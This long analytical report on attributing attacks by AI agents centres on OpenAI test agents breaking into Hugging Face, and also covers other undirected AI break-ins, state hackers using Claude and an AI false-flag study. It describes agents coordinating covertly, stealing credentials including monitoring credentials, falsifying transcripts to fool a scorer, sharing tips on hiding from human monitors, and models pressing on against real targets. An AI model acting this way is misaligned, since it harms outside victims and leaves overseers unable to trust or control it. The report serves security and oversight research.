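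Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents were still running. On 19 July they were breaking into more of OpenAI's network. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in those five and a half hours, including credentials for the monitoring software.

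OpenAI also acted before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face, stopping the tests because of the intrusion into its own network. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. On 29 July it found and shut down another version. Only OpenAI could have taken these broader measures, and it first had to know which model was responsible.

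Hugging Face had called the FBI before learning from OpenAI who was responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. If it had, investigators would have spent that week looking for a human attacker.

### Two halves of the same evidence

OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected. It was a Hugging Face customer and had just read about the break-in.

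The sources disagree about the date of this contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists it under 16 July. Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Perhaps Wolf did not know about, or did not count, a routine customer inquiry. The discrepancy does not affect the attribution, because OpenAI says it learned nothing about its agents' role from the inquiry.

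The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests inside OpenAI's research network. It also contained no reference to Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it saw no connection at the time. When staff followed up, they found that the agents had been storing files in an account on another company's service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, as a security team normally would.

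Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. From this reply, OpenAI learned that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

The credentials alone would not have shown who carried out the attack. The agents had found 14 users' access keys in a public dataset, where any other intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI does not say whether the two replaced credentials were of this kind or came from inside Hugging Face's systems. The password to the storage account had also leaked onto the public internet. But it is hard to believe that an unrelated intruder took the same credentials, used the same storage account and left the name of the same OpenAI server, all within a few days. OpenAI also had the agents'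 records and could use them to reconstruct the attack step by step.

The server name is the most interesting of these clues because it means Hugging Face had OpenAI's name somewhere in its evidence. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face noticed the name or how it interpreted it. There were at least three possible explanations. The attacker might have been working from inside OpenAI, have broken into OpenAI and used its server to reach Hugging Face, or have planted the name to mislead people. The officials who suspected Iraq in 1998 settled too early on one explanation for a similar clue.

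It makes sense to call the company and ask about such a clue. If someone had mentioned the server name when OpenAI made its inquiry on 17 July, the two companies might have found the connection three days sooner. We do not know whether Hugging Face had noticed the name by then, or whether the person answering a customer's question would have had any reason to mention it.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on 21 July that the two companies' first public accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials, and Hugging Face emphasised a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both. An attacker who denied responsibility could easily have used this difference to cast doubt on the attribution, but here both companies agreed on the attribution and could work out the details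 later.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to realise earlier that its agents were getting out. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission. The team also saw it using a "message board", which agents had improvised by leaving notes for each other in a system for storing software packages.

On 27 June, monitoring software detected something scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the scanning to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and found that the agents were using the package system to post messages and to reach the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

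The package system broke down on 4 July under the load from the agents' activity. When staff investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken full control of the system. They switched it off, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws they had found and reported the vulnerability to the system's maker. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the following day.

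In June, staff correctly attributed the activity to the agents from a single alert, but they seem to have underestimated what it meant. ExploitGym tests whether agents can break into things, so someone on call who has just seen hacking is probably reassured to learn that it came from the test. In July, staff treated the incident as a faulty and compromised server, which they repaired competently. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication at that time.

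There were also organisational reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that this sort of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and has since begun to write rules for when staff must escalate it. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

Warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight, and the sighting in May may have been one of many strange things that agents did that month. The events of early July are harder to excuse, because OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a piece of its infrastructure, without understanding how the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

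An even earlier episode came to light only in September. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He told Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents, though nobody found evidence that the agents got in. OpenAI's August report had mentioned an agent using someone's exposed Hugging Face key on 13 May, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the report described.

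Attributing the May probing took about four months, even though the victim and the developer were the same as in July. The main difference was that the July attack did obvious damage, so people looked for an attacker. The victim noticed the July attack almost at once, so the nine-day figure is not a good guide to how long it takes to attribute quieter attacks.

### What the agents were after

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI identified the right models but simplified their motive. The company said that the models had looked for secret information to cheat on the test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Much of the press took this to mean that the models were stealing the answers.

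METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI systems, reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flag", the code that proves a task is complete, for any task in the test, so they had little need for stolen answers.

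But the agents believed, wrongly, that the test's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't get what they wanted, but they did obtain, among other things, partial solutions to a different security test, CyberGym.

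The evidence for this motive is unusually direct because the models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that include it. In the anthrax case, prosecutors had to infer a motive from the state of Bruce Ivins's vaccine programme. A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it, but here many agents gave similar reasons and chose targets consistent with them. Agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway.

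The agents were also trying to falsify their own records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined were false in places. The falsifications found were small, and by 13 July the agents had not found a way to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript. They were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. The falsifications seem to be a weak reason to distrust the overall account but a better reason to worry about the next case, because an agent that wanted to hide an attack from people would need much the same tools.

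The investigation was also narrow. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own inquiry and the earlier incidents were outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although they write that, apart from the removals they noted, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

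Their work is therefore independent evidence about what the agents did and why, but it does not confirm when OpenAI's staff first realised what had happened. The dates from 17 to 20 July come largely from OpenAI, with partial support from Wolf and from Reuters' unnamed sources.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI has also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. These instructions are the nearest equivalent to the captain's orders in Lin's story of the Elbonian warship. The investigators presumably saw them in the transcripts, and nothing in their findings suggests that anybody ordered the attack. Such an order would have made little sense, since OpenAI gained nothing from the attack. Still, the public cannot read the instructions for itself, although they are the most important document.

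### Why it took only nine days

The companies could compare notes because both had kept records. Hugging Face had its own logs and had also recovered the agents' logs from an outside computer that they had used during the attack. The agents had encrypted many of their commands but carelessly left the keys behind. OpenAI had preserved the files in the storage account, which is where it found the credentials. If it had simply deleted the account to clean up, it would have had nothing to ask Hugging Face about. (Later research on tracing agents through their vendors' logs relies on such records too.)

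Luck also played a part. OpenAI began its investigation on 19 July because the agents were attacking its own network, and it says this activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had finished their runs by 12 July. If the rest had not attacked OpenAI's network after that, the alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have gone on responding only as a concerned customer for much longer. Hugging Face would still have had the server name and could have used it to trace the attack to OpenAI's agents, but it would first have had to rule out a hacker using OpenAI's machines to relay the attack.

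Hugging Face's public disclosure may have mattered less than the fact that it had investigated properly and knew which credentials it had replaced. Even if OpenAI had never heard of the attack, it would presumably have reported the stolen credentials on 20 July and received the same reply.

OpenAI's quick admission also mattered. It called on 20 July for another reason, but once it understood the reply, it disclosed its role to Hugging Face the same day and to the public the next. It had reason to keep quiet, since Reuters reported that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. But silence would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and had an OpenAI server in its evidence. A small firm running an open-weight model on rented computers would have had less to fear from staying silent, and it might have kept no logs. Its victim would then have known only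 how the attacker behaved and perhaps that it was an AI, which would have done little to identify who ran it.

Finally, Hugging Face is based in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco. They already did business together, the same police force could investigate both, and neither had much reason to see the other as an enemy. After about a day of working with OpenAI, Delangue wrote that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

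He might have been much less generous to a laboratory in China, and American officials probably would have been too. The intruders had taken credentials and source code from an important American AI company and had shown a special interest in cybersecurity data. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to want that data, though Wolf thought a criminal would not. If a Chinese laboratory had said that its agents had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's had, it would have had little chance of being believed unless it handed over its logs, including details of an unreleased model.

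## Other attacks by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face noticed the agents in its systems and called the FBI. The Australian government didn't notice when an AI agent broke into one of its health websites in June 2026, and learned of it in September from OpenAI, which had been running the agent. AI systems attacked several other organisations that year without anyone telling them to, and few of those organisations are known to have spotted the attack themselves.

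### Undirected attacks in 2026

The table uses "attack" loosely. It includes attempts that failed and a wiki that agents filled with their own messages.

| Case | Date of the act | Who noticed first | Developer learned | Victim learned | Public learned | Victim's suspect meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model (early Opus 4.6), outside systems | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September | No record found |
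| Three Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | 27 July for two of them | 30 July | Nobody, for two of them; no record found for the third |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Irregular, apparently | Late July | No record found | 18 September | No record found |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | About two months, including June | The wiki's moderators, apparently | No record found | No record found | By 7 September | No record found |
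| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | August | 10 September | 24 September | Nobody |
| OpenAI agents, US government sites | Summer | OpenAI and outside researchers | No record found | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | No record found |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (author) | Unknown user of a jailbroken or open-weight model |
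| UK AI Security Institute's test agents, outside people and organisations | 25–28 July | The institute | By 4 August | No record found | 4 August | No record found |
| OpenAI model, a real website | No record found | Irregular, apparently | Late July | No record found | 4 August | No record found |
| Meta's Muse Spark, one company | No record found | Irregular | Late July | No record found | 5 August | No record found |

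Five of these rows come from tests run with Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking skills for their developers. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on machines with no internet access, but a mistake left the machines connected. In one of the Gemini cases, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A single mistake seems to have caused all five cases, so the table contains far fewer than ten independent cases.

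The models in those tests had instructions to attack, but only an invented target. The break-ins still count as undirected because nobody wanted the models to enter a real company's systems. The agent on the Medicare portal was looking up public spending on medicines and had no instruction to attack anything.

### How one discovery led to the others

Most of these cases came to light because Hugging Face had noticed its intruders. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found all three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and says neither company had known about the open connection before the search. Irregular informed the other developers in late July.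 OpenAI was also reviewing its own agents' use of the internet, and found the Medicare case in August.

The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Finding it took about a day once someone looked. Anthropic needed only a reason to search, not a new method like the one the anthrax investigators needed.

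Anthropic's search was also incomplete, because the AI agent that went through 141,006 test runs missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in that set, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for six to eight months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

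This second search is better evidence that Anthropic has found the worst cases, though it relied on one Claude model to identify what another had done. Anthropic also tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. This monitor would have missed one of the four attacks, because the attacking model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

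### Victims who had noticed nothing

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations on 27 July, and neither had detected the activity. In one of the three attacks, the model had copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A company that found records missing, with no reason to suspect an AI test, would presumably have blamed a software fault or a human intruder.

In another attack, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Containing that part of the attack did not require identifying who was behind it. But removing the program did not undo the damage, because the model had already obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

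The Medicare case has the best-documented delays. The agent entered the statistics portal on 18 June and got around repeated blocks to reach non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI discovered the activity sometime in August, 44 to 74 days later. It wrote to the government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days, and attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

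OpenAI sent its message to a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. The department took five days to pass the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. An official who opened the email had some reason for caution, because anyone can write to a government claiming to be an AI company whose agent has broken in. Officials have to verify even a confession, and a phone call from the right person at OpenAI could have made that much easier.

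Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. The two sides had not settled what the agent did. Services Australia, which runs the portal, said the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking.

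Nobody in Canberra suspected anything, so nobody suspected the wrong party. If the agent had knocked the portal offline in June, ministers would immediately have been asked who was responsible, at least six weeks before OpenAI knew that its agent had been there. Australian companies had suffered a series of hacking attempts over the previous four years, so journalists would have had plenty of other suspects to suggest. Even if OpenAI was honest, it could not have corrected them until it had searched its own records.

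Victims may struggle to recognise an attack even after someone tells them about it. On 25 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted with the websites of three US government bodies that summer. One agent used login details it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau. Agents also shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, on another website. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, said that an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site.

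OpenAI had told the agencies in the preceding weeks and said that none of this amounted to a breach. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the SEC was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information, and that the Education Department had found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases. Both statements are compatible with a failed attempt, but they leave Transluce's research as the main public evidence that an attempt took place.

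### What outsiders could trace

Transluce could investigate because the agents had left traces where outsiders could see them. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective likewise investigated traces on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports their finding that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, using the pages to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

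About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This clue turned out to be right, but it was very weak evidence on its own. Anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have chosen the same names, and an agent can pick a name unrelated to its developer. If the names had referred to a Chinese laboratory, that laboratory would have been an equally obvious suspect to the researchers.

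The timing was better evidence. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses had looked at the wiki, and the researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. A prankster would have had to know about those visits to stop at the right moment. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but did not say when the company learned of the incident.

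Other researchers soon found more websites that the agents had reached. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, calls the agents only "seemingly" OpenAI's. That caution was sensible, because outsiders usually need the developer's records to prove whose agent was responsible. Transluce reported further suspicious activity on the sites of the Justice Department and several American states, but could not definitively tie all of it to OpenAI. The activity Transluce detected went back to at least March, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*.

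### A message from a stranger

In late July, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned action on the live internet while attempting two of its hacking exercises with their usual safeguards switched off. In its report, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute counted 19 such cases across 122 attempts, and some of the actions were directed at "real people and organisations". As far as the institute knows, these actions all failed and harmed nobody.

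Scientific American reports that an agent using Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, that one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple, and that the institute saw signs of possible deception. This time the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The tests also started four days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, when the danger was already known.

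The people targeted had far less information. A volunteer who maintains a free software package, for example, might get a message from a stranger with a plausible name, offering an improvement to the code. She can check the age of the stranger's account, ask others about the stranger, and read the code before accepting it. If something looks wrong, she can refuse the change, which would be enough to protect the package.

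The maintainer would have almost no way of finding out that the stranger was an AI model, and even less chance of learning that a British government body was running it as a test. In 2024 a software engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and had then added a back door to it. Many security specialists suspected a state. A maintainer who remembered that case might well suspect that a foreign intelligence service was behind the stranger's suspicious contribution, which would be a reasonable but mistaken inference.

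The institute could have corrected her quickly, because it had the records and published its findings a week after the tests ended. But she would first have had to learn that the stranger was one of the 19 cases. She could not learn that from a public report that leaves out the names of the targets, so somebody would have to contact her directly. The institute has also been adding monitoring that should block such behaviour by models as it happens, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

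### Knowing which model did it but not why

Once developers searched their records, they could usually tell which model had carried out an attack, but they found it harder to establish why it had done so. Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks, although it had complete records of what its models had done and written.

In its July account, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and Claude had seemed to believe this. On 9 September the company wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. The models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

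Anthropic based the new explanation partly on experiments. It restarted Claude Mythos 5 at various points in the attack and edited what the model saw to make its surroundings look more obviously real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a separate test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the attack without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack.

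Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Two models from the same developer had attacked real organisations in similar tests for somewhat different reasons, and "Claude thought it was a simulation" was a poor description of both.

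The revision is probably a sign of a serious investigation, since the second account is less flattering to Anthropic than the first, but to an outside government it could look like a suspect changing his story. The first explanation also came when public attention was greatest, and many people will have heard only that one. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the attacks. The investigators at OpenAI had only six days there.

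Google's explanation for Gemini has had less scrutiny. The company said the model had believed the three real websites were part of its test and had stopped on its own each time. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Anthropic's experiments give some reason to doubt that conclusion. One of its models had also stopped on realising that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the same situation, the model kept attacking in most of the runs. Three stops out of three is mildly encouraging, and Gemini may be more reliable, but Google would need to repeat the situation many times to show that.

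### The attacks that are missing

Almost everything in the table depends on records that developers or testers kept and searched, but they did not always choose to publish what they found. In five of the ten rows, someone else told the public first. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) says the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the Gemini case. That report came about seven weeks after Irregular informed Google. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) says The Information first reported Meta's case. Albanese announced the Medicare breach, Reuters reported the wiki case, and the *New York Times* reported the case involving US government sites.

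Those reporters and officials mostly publicised things that a developer already knew. An attack would go unreported if no developer found it and the agent left no public traces. Andrew Yoon of the Californian nonprofit CivAI identified 18 further websites that OpenAI's agents had used. He told Reuters it was "almost certain" that more was going on (The Express Tribune, 2026). He was describing one of the world's best-resourced AI companies, in the summer when it was most closely watched.

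All the models in the table came from four American developers, so it provides very little evidence about how agents from Chinese companies behave, or agents that small firms run on open-weight models. Those organisations may have had fewer such incidents, or they may have kept worse records, searched them less or decided not to disclose what they found. An American victim would therefore be mistaken to conclude that an attack by a Chinese model must be deliberate just because nearly all known accidents involve American models.

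The table is also a poor guide to the average time attribution takes because, like the collections of older attacks, it leaves out recent cases that will take a long time to solve. The harm was also mostly small. Hamit (2026) notes in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that even the Meta and OpenAI cases involving Irregular required no sophisticated escape from the test. Nobody had to decide on sanctions or an arrest while the attacker was unknown, so the nearly empty column of suspects is no evidence that victims would avoid blaming an innocent party after a more harmful attack.

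### Attacks that people ordered

In other attacks, people deliberately used an AI system. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. They got into a few of them, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Anthropic said it detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it identified them.

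If that account is right, Anthropic caught its hostile customers much faster than it noticed its own tests going wrong. One reason is that it ran the tests with the monitoring used on its public service switched off, which removed one way of detecting such problems.

Outsiders found it harder to assess the attribution to a Chinese state group. Anthropic claimed high confidence, but security researchers complained that its report included none of the usual indicators, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that would have helped them look for the same intruders. The report also did not explain how Anthropic could tell a state-sponsored group from Chinese criminals or someone pretending to be Chinese. Some critics doubted that Claude had done as much of the work as Anthropic said. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented its successes.

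Anthropic very probably did see somebody use Claude for an intrusion campaign, because it had the instructions that the attackers typed. But the public has to rely on Anthropic's statement that the accounts were linked to a government. The company may have had good evidence that it could not publish, either because doing so would have helped the attackers or because an intelligence agency had supplied it. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it policed them well. On the published evidence, an outsider could reasonably have high confidence that the campaign happened but only moderate confidence that a government sponsored it.

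Google also withheld details when it reported in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "good reasons" for doing so. By September, Google had found an alleged China-linked group using Gemini to design an automated hacking system. SiliconANGLE reports that the group got no further than trying to build it, and that Google had not yet seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

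If Google has a roughly complete picture of what hostile hackers do, an attack in 2026 with no sign of human guidance was a modest clue that an agent had escaped from a test. The Hugging Face intrusion would have fitted that description. This clue won't stay useful for long, because Google also reports that hackers are increasingly letting their models make the decisions.

The language used in an attack is an even weaker clue. A developer can see whether a customer writes in Chinese or Russian, and analysts may find comments in one of those languages in a malicious program. That might help to identify the programmer's community, but Chinese speakers live in Taiwan and Singapore as well as in China, and many Ukrainians speak Russian. Forging such comments used to require a good command of the language, and a native speaker might have noticed mistakes, but now anyone can use a language model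 to write fluent comments in either language.

An agent that nobody is directing could leave the same false clue without intent to deceive. Models tend to continue in the language of the text they are processing. An American company's agent that had been working through Russian documents might write its comments in Russian, and an investigator who found them on a damaged computer would have reason to suspect Russia.

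## Experiments on tracing attackers: AI agents and engineered organisms

In *Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told a single AI model to behave like five well-known state hacking groups in turn. They tried to copy dozens of habits at once, whereas a fluent comment in Russian copies only one habit of a Russian hacker. Much of what the model did matched the published descriptions of those groups. They concluded that AI fundamentally undermines attribution by tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and used the word "collapse" in their subtitle. Their measurements are a good reason to give TTPs less weight, but they don't support such a strong conclusion.

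### One model imitating five groups

Two of the groups belong to Russia's GRU: APT28, and Sandworm, the unit whose officers the United States charged over NotPetya. APT29 belongs to the SVR, which the United States blames for SolarWinds. APT41 is a Chinese group that spies for the state and also steals for profit, and Lazarus is North Korean. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's name for a skilled and patient group of attackers, usually one with a government behind it.)

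All five have a page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups known to use them. Balassone and colleagues used each page to write long instructions describing the group's aims, habits and favourite techniques. The attacker was otherwise the same every time: Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and, on a given network, the same orders.

One simulated network represented a technology company with about 20 machines. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines between them. In every run an AI defender had half an hour to prepare and then about five and a half hours to fight off the attacker. The defender was Opus 4.6 in half of the runs and a much smaller model in the rest. There was one run for each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defenders, 20 in total.

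In each of the ten runs against the company, the attackers took over between two and twelve machines, and in three of those runs the defender never noticed them. On the other network, all ten attacks failed or ended in stalemate, mainly because barriers between parts of the network stopped the attackers from spreading. Changing preset passwords beforehand helped the defenders more than anything they did after spotting an attack. Defenders can set up barriers and change passwords without knowing who the attacker is.

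For the ten successful runs, Balassone and colleagues listed the techniques the agent used while imitating each group and counted how many appear in that group's official profile.

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

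Each percentage is the share of the agent's techniques that match the profile, regardless of how much of the profile the agent covered. An intruder who used only two techniques, both on Lazarus's page, would score 100 percent.

### Would an analyst have named the wrong group?

We do not know whom an independent analyst would have named as the attacker, because the researchers did not ask one. They compared the agent's actions with the same ATT&CK pages they had used to write its instructions, so a high score shows mainly that the agent followed those instructions.

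An imitation of one group can mislead an analyst only if it looks more like that group than like any other. If 71 percent of the techniques in an intrusion are on APT28's page and at most 30 percent are on any other group's page, the match with APT28 is a useful clue. But if 68 percent are on APT29's page, the match hardly helps the analyst choose between the GRU and the SVR. Balassone and colleagues do not report how well each imitation matched the other four groups.

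The profiles overlap a good deal. At least a dozen of the techniques the agents used, such as logging in with valid accounts and searching files for passwords, are on the paper's lists for all five groups. These techniques would count as matches whichever group the agent was supposed to be.

The agents also behaved much alike. All 20 runs began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten successful runs, the attacker took over the defender's own monitoring software, although none of the five profiles included instructions to do so. Differences between the groups appeared only later in the intrusions. At one point the researchers write that a defender could not tell the groups apart because the emulation is "too generic".

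If all AI attackers look alike, a careful analyst concludes that their habits do not identify anyone, whereas a successful false flag leads the same analyst to blame the wrong government. The researchers reasonably argue that one intrusion could have both a generic beginning and a distinctive end, but the experiment does not show how an analyst would weigh the two.

It also left out much of the evidence that analysts use. The agents wrote no custom malware and made no serious attempt to cover their tracks. Kaspersky recognised the planted evidence in Olympic Destroyer from details of how the program was built, and these runs produced nothing comparable to examine. Analysts also look at the servers and accounts an attacker used, the choice of victims and communications that intelligence agencies have intercepted. Reading an ATT&CK page gives an agent no control over what those agencies intercept.

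Several authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agents and supplies the smaller defending model to governments. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which provided the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests, although both companies could gain if customers came to fear AI attackers. This makes an independent repeat of the study desirable, but it doesn't suggest that the counts are wrong. In a preliminary test with independently developed software, imitations of APT28 and APT29 scored in the same range.

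The study does show that imitating another attacker has become easier. Whoever forged the evidence in Olympic Destroyer had to know Lazarus's programs well, whereas here a public web page and a commercial model were enough to produce a partial likeness. A match with a public profile was never proof of who was responsible, and it should now count for less.

The researchers did not test an agent that imitates nobody. That experiment would have been the most informative one for undirected attacks, because an agent that has escaped from a test has no persona. If its ordinary behaviour happened to match 60 percent of Sandworm's page, an analyst might suspect the GRU even though no one had planted any evidence.

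### Asking the vendor to search its logs

Hugging Face's staff could tell from the intruders' behaviour that they were AI agents, but not who was operating them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, May 2026), since revised to discuss that attack, proposes a way to identify an agent's operator without relying on the agent's behaviour. It starts from the fact that most capable agents depend on a vendor, a company that hosts the AI model and charges for its use. The agent's other software may run on the operator's computer, but whenever the agent has to decide what to do, it sends text to the vendor's model. The vendor records that text together with the customer's account.

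The victim can therefore see what the agent is doing but not which account is behind it. The vendor can link each of its many sessions to an account but does not know which one is causing harm.

Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a shop's help desk. An authorised investigator, perhaps from the police or a platform's abuse team, replies as the help desk and includes a unique reference number. The agent passes the reply to its model at 14:05. The investigator asks each model vendor to search its logs between 14:00 and 14:10 for that number. The vendor that finds it can warn the customer running the agent or shut the agent down, and can give the investigator the customer's details if the law allows. The investigator does not see anyone else's sessions.

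Reference numbers are sometimes lost when an agent's software summarises a web page or transcribes a phone call before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that survive a change of wording. The investigator secretly picks a few features from a list of about 30, such as a topic or a style of writing, and works them into the content. Each feature is fairly common, but few sessions at a given moment will contain most of the chosen ones. The vendor finds those sessions with a small classifier, a program trained to recognise the features.

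In the main tests, the investigator planted five features. A session counted as a match if the classifier found at least three of them in a conversation, or four in a web page or hacking exercise.

| Content the agent read | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

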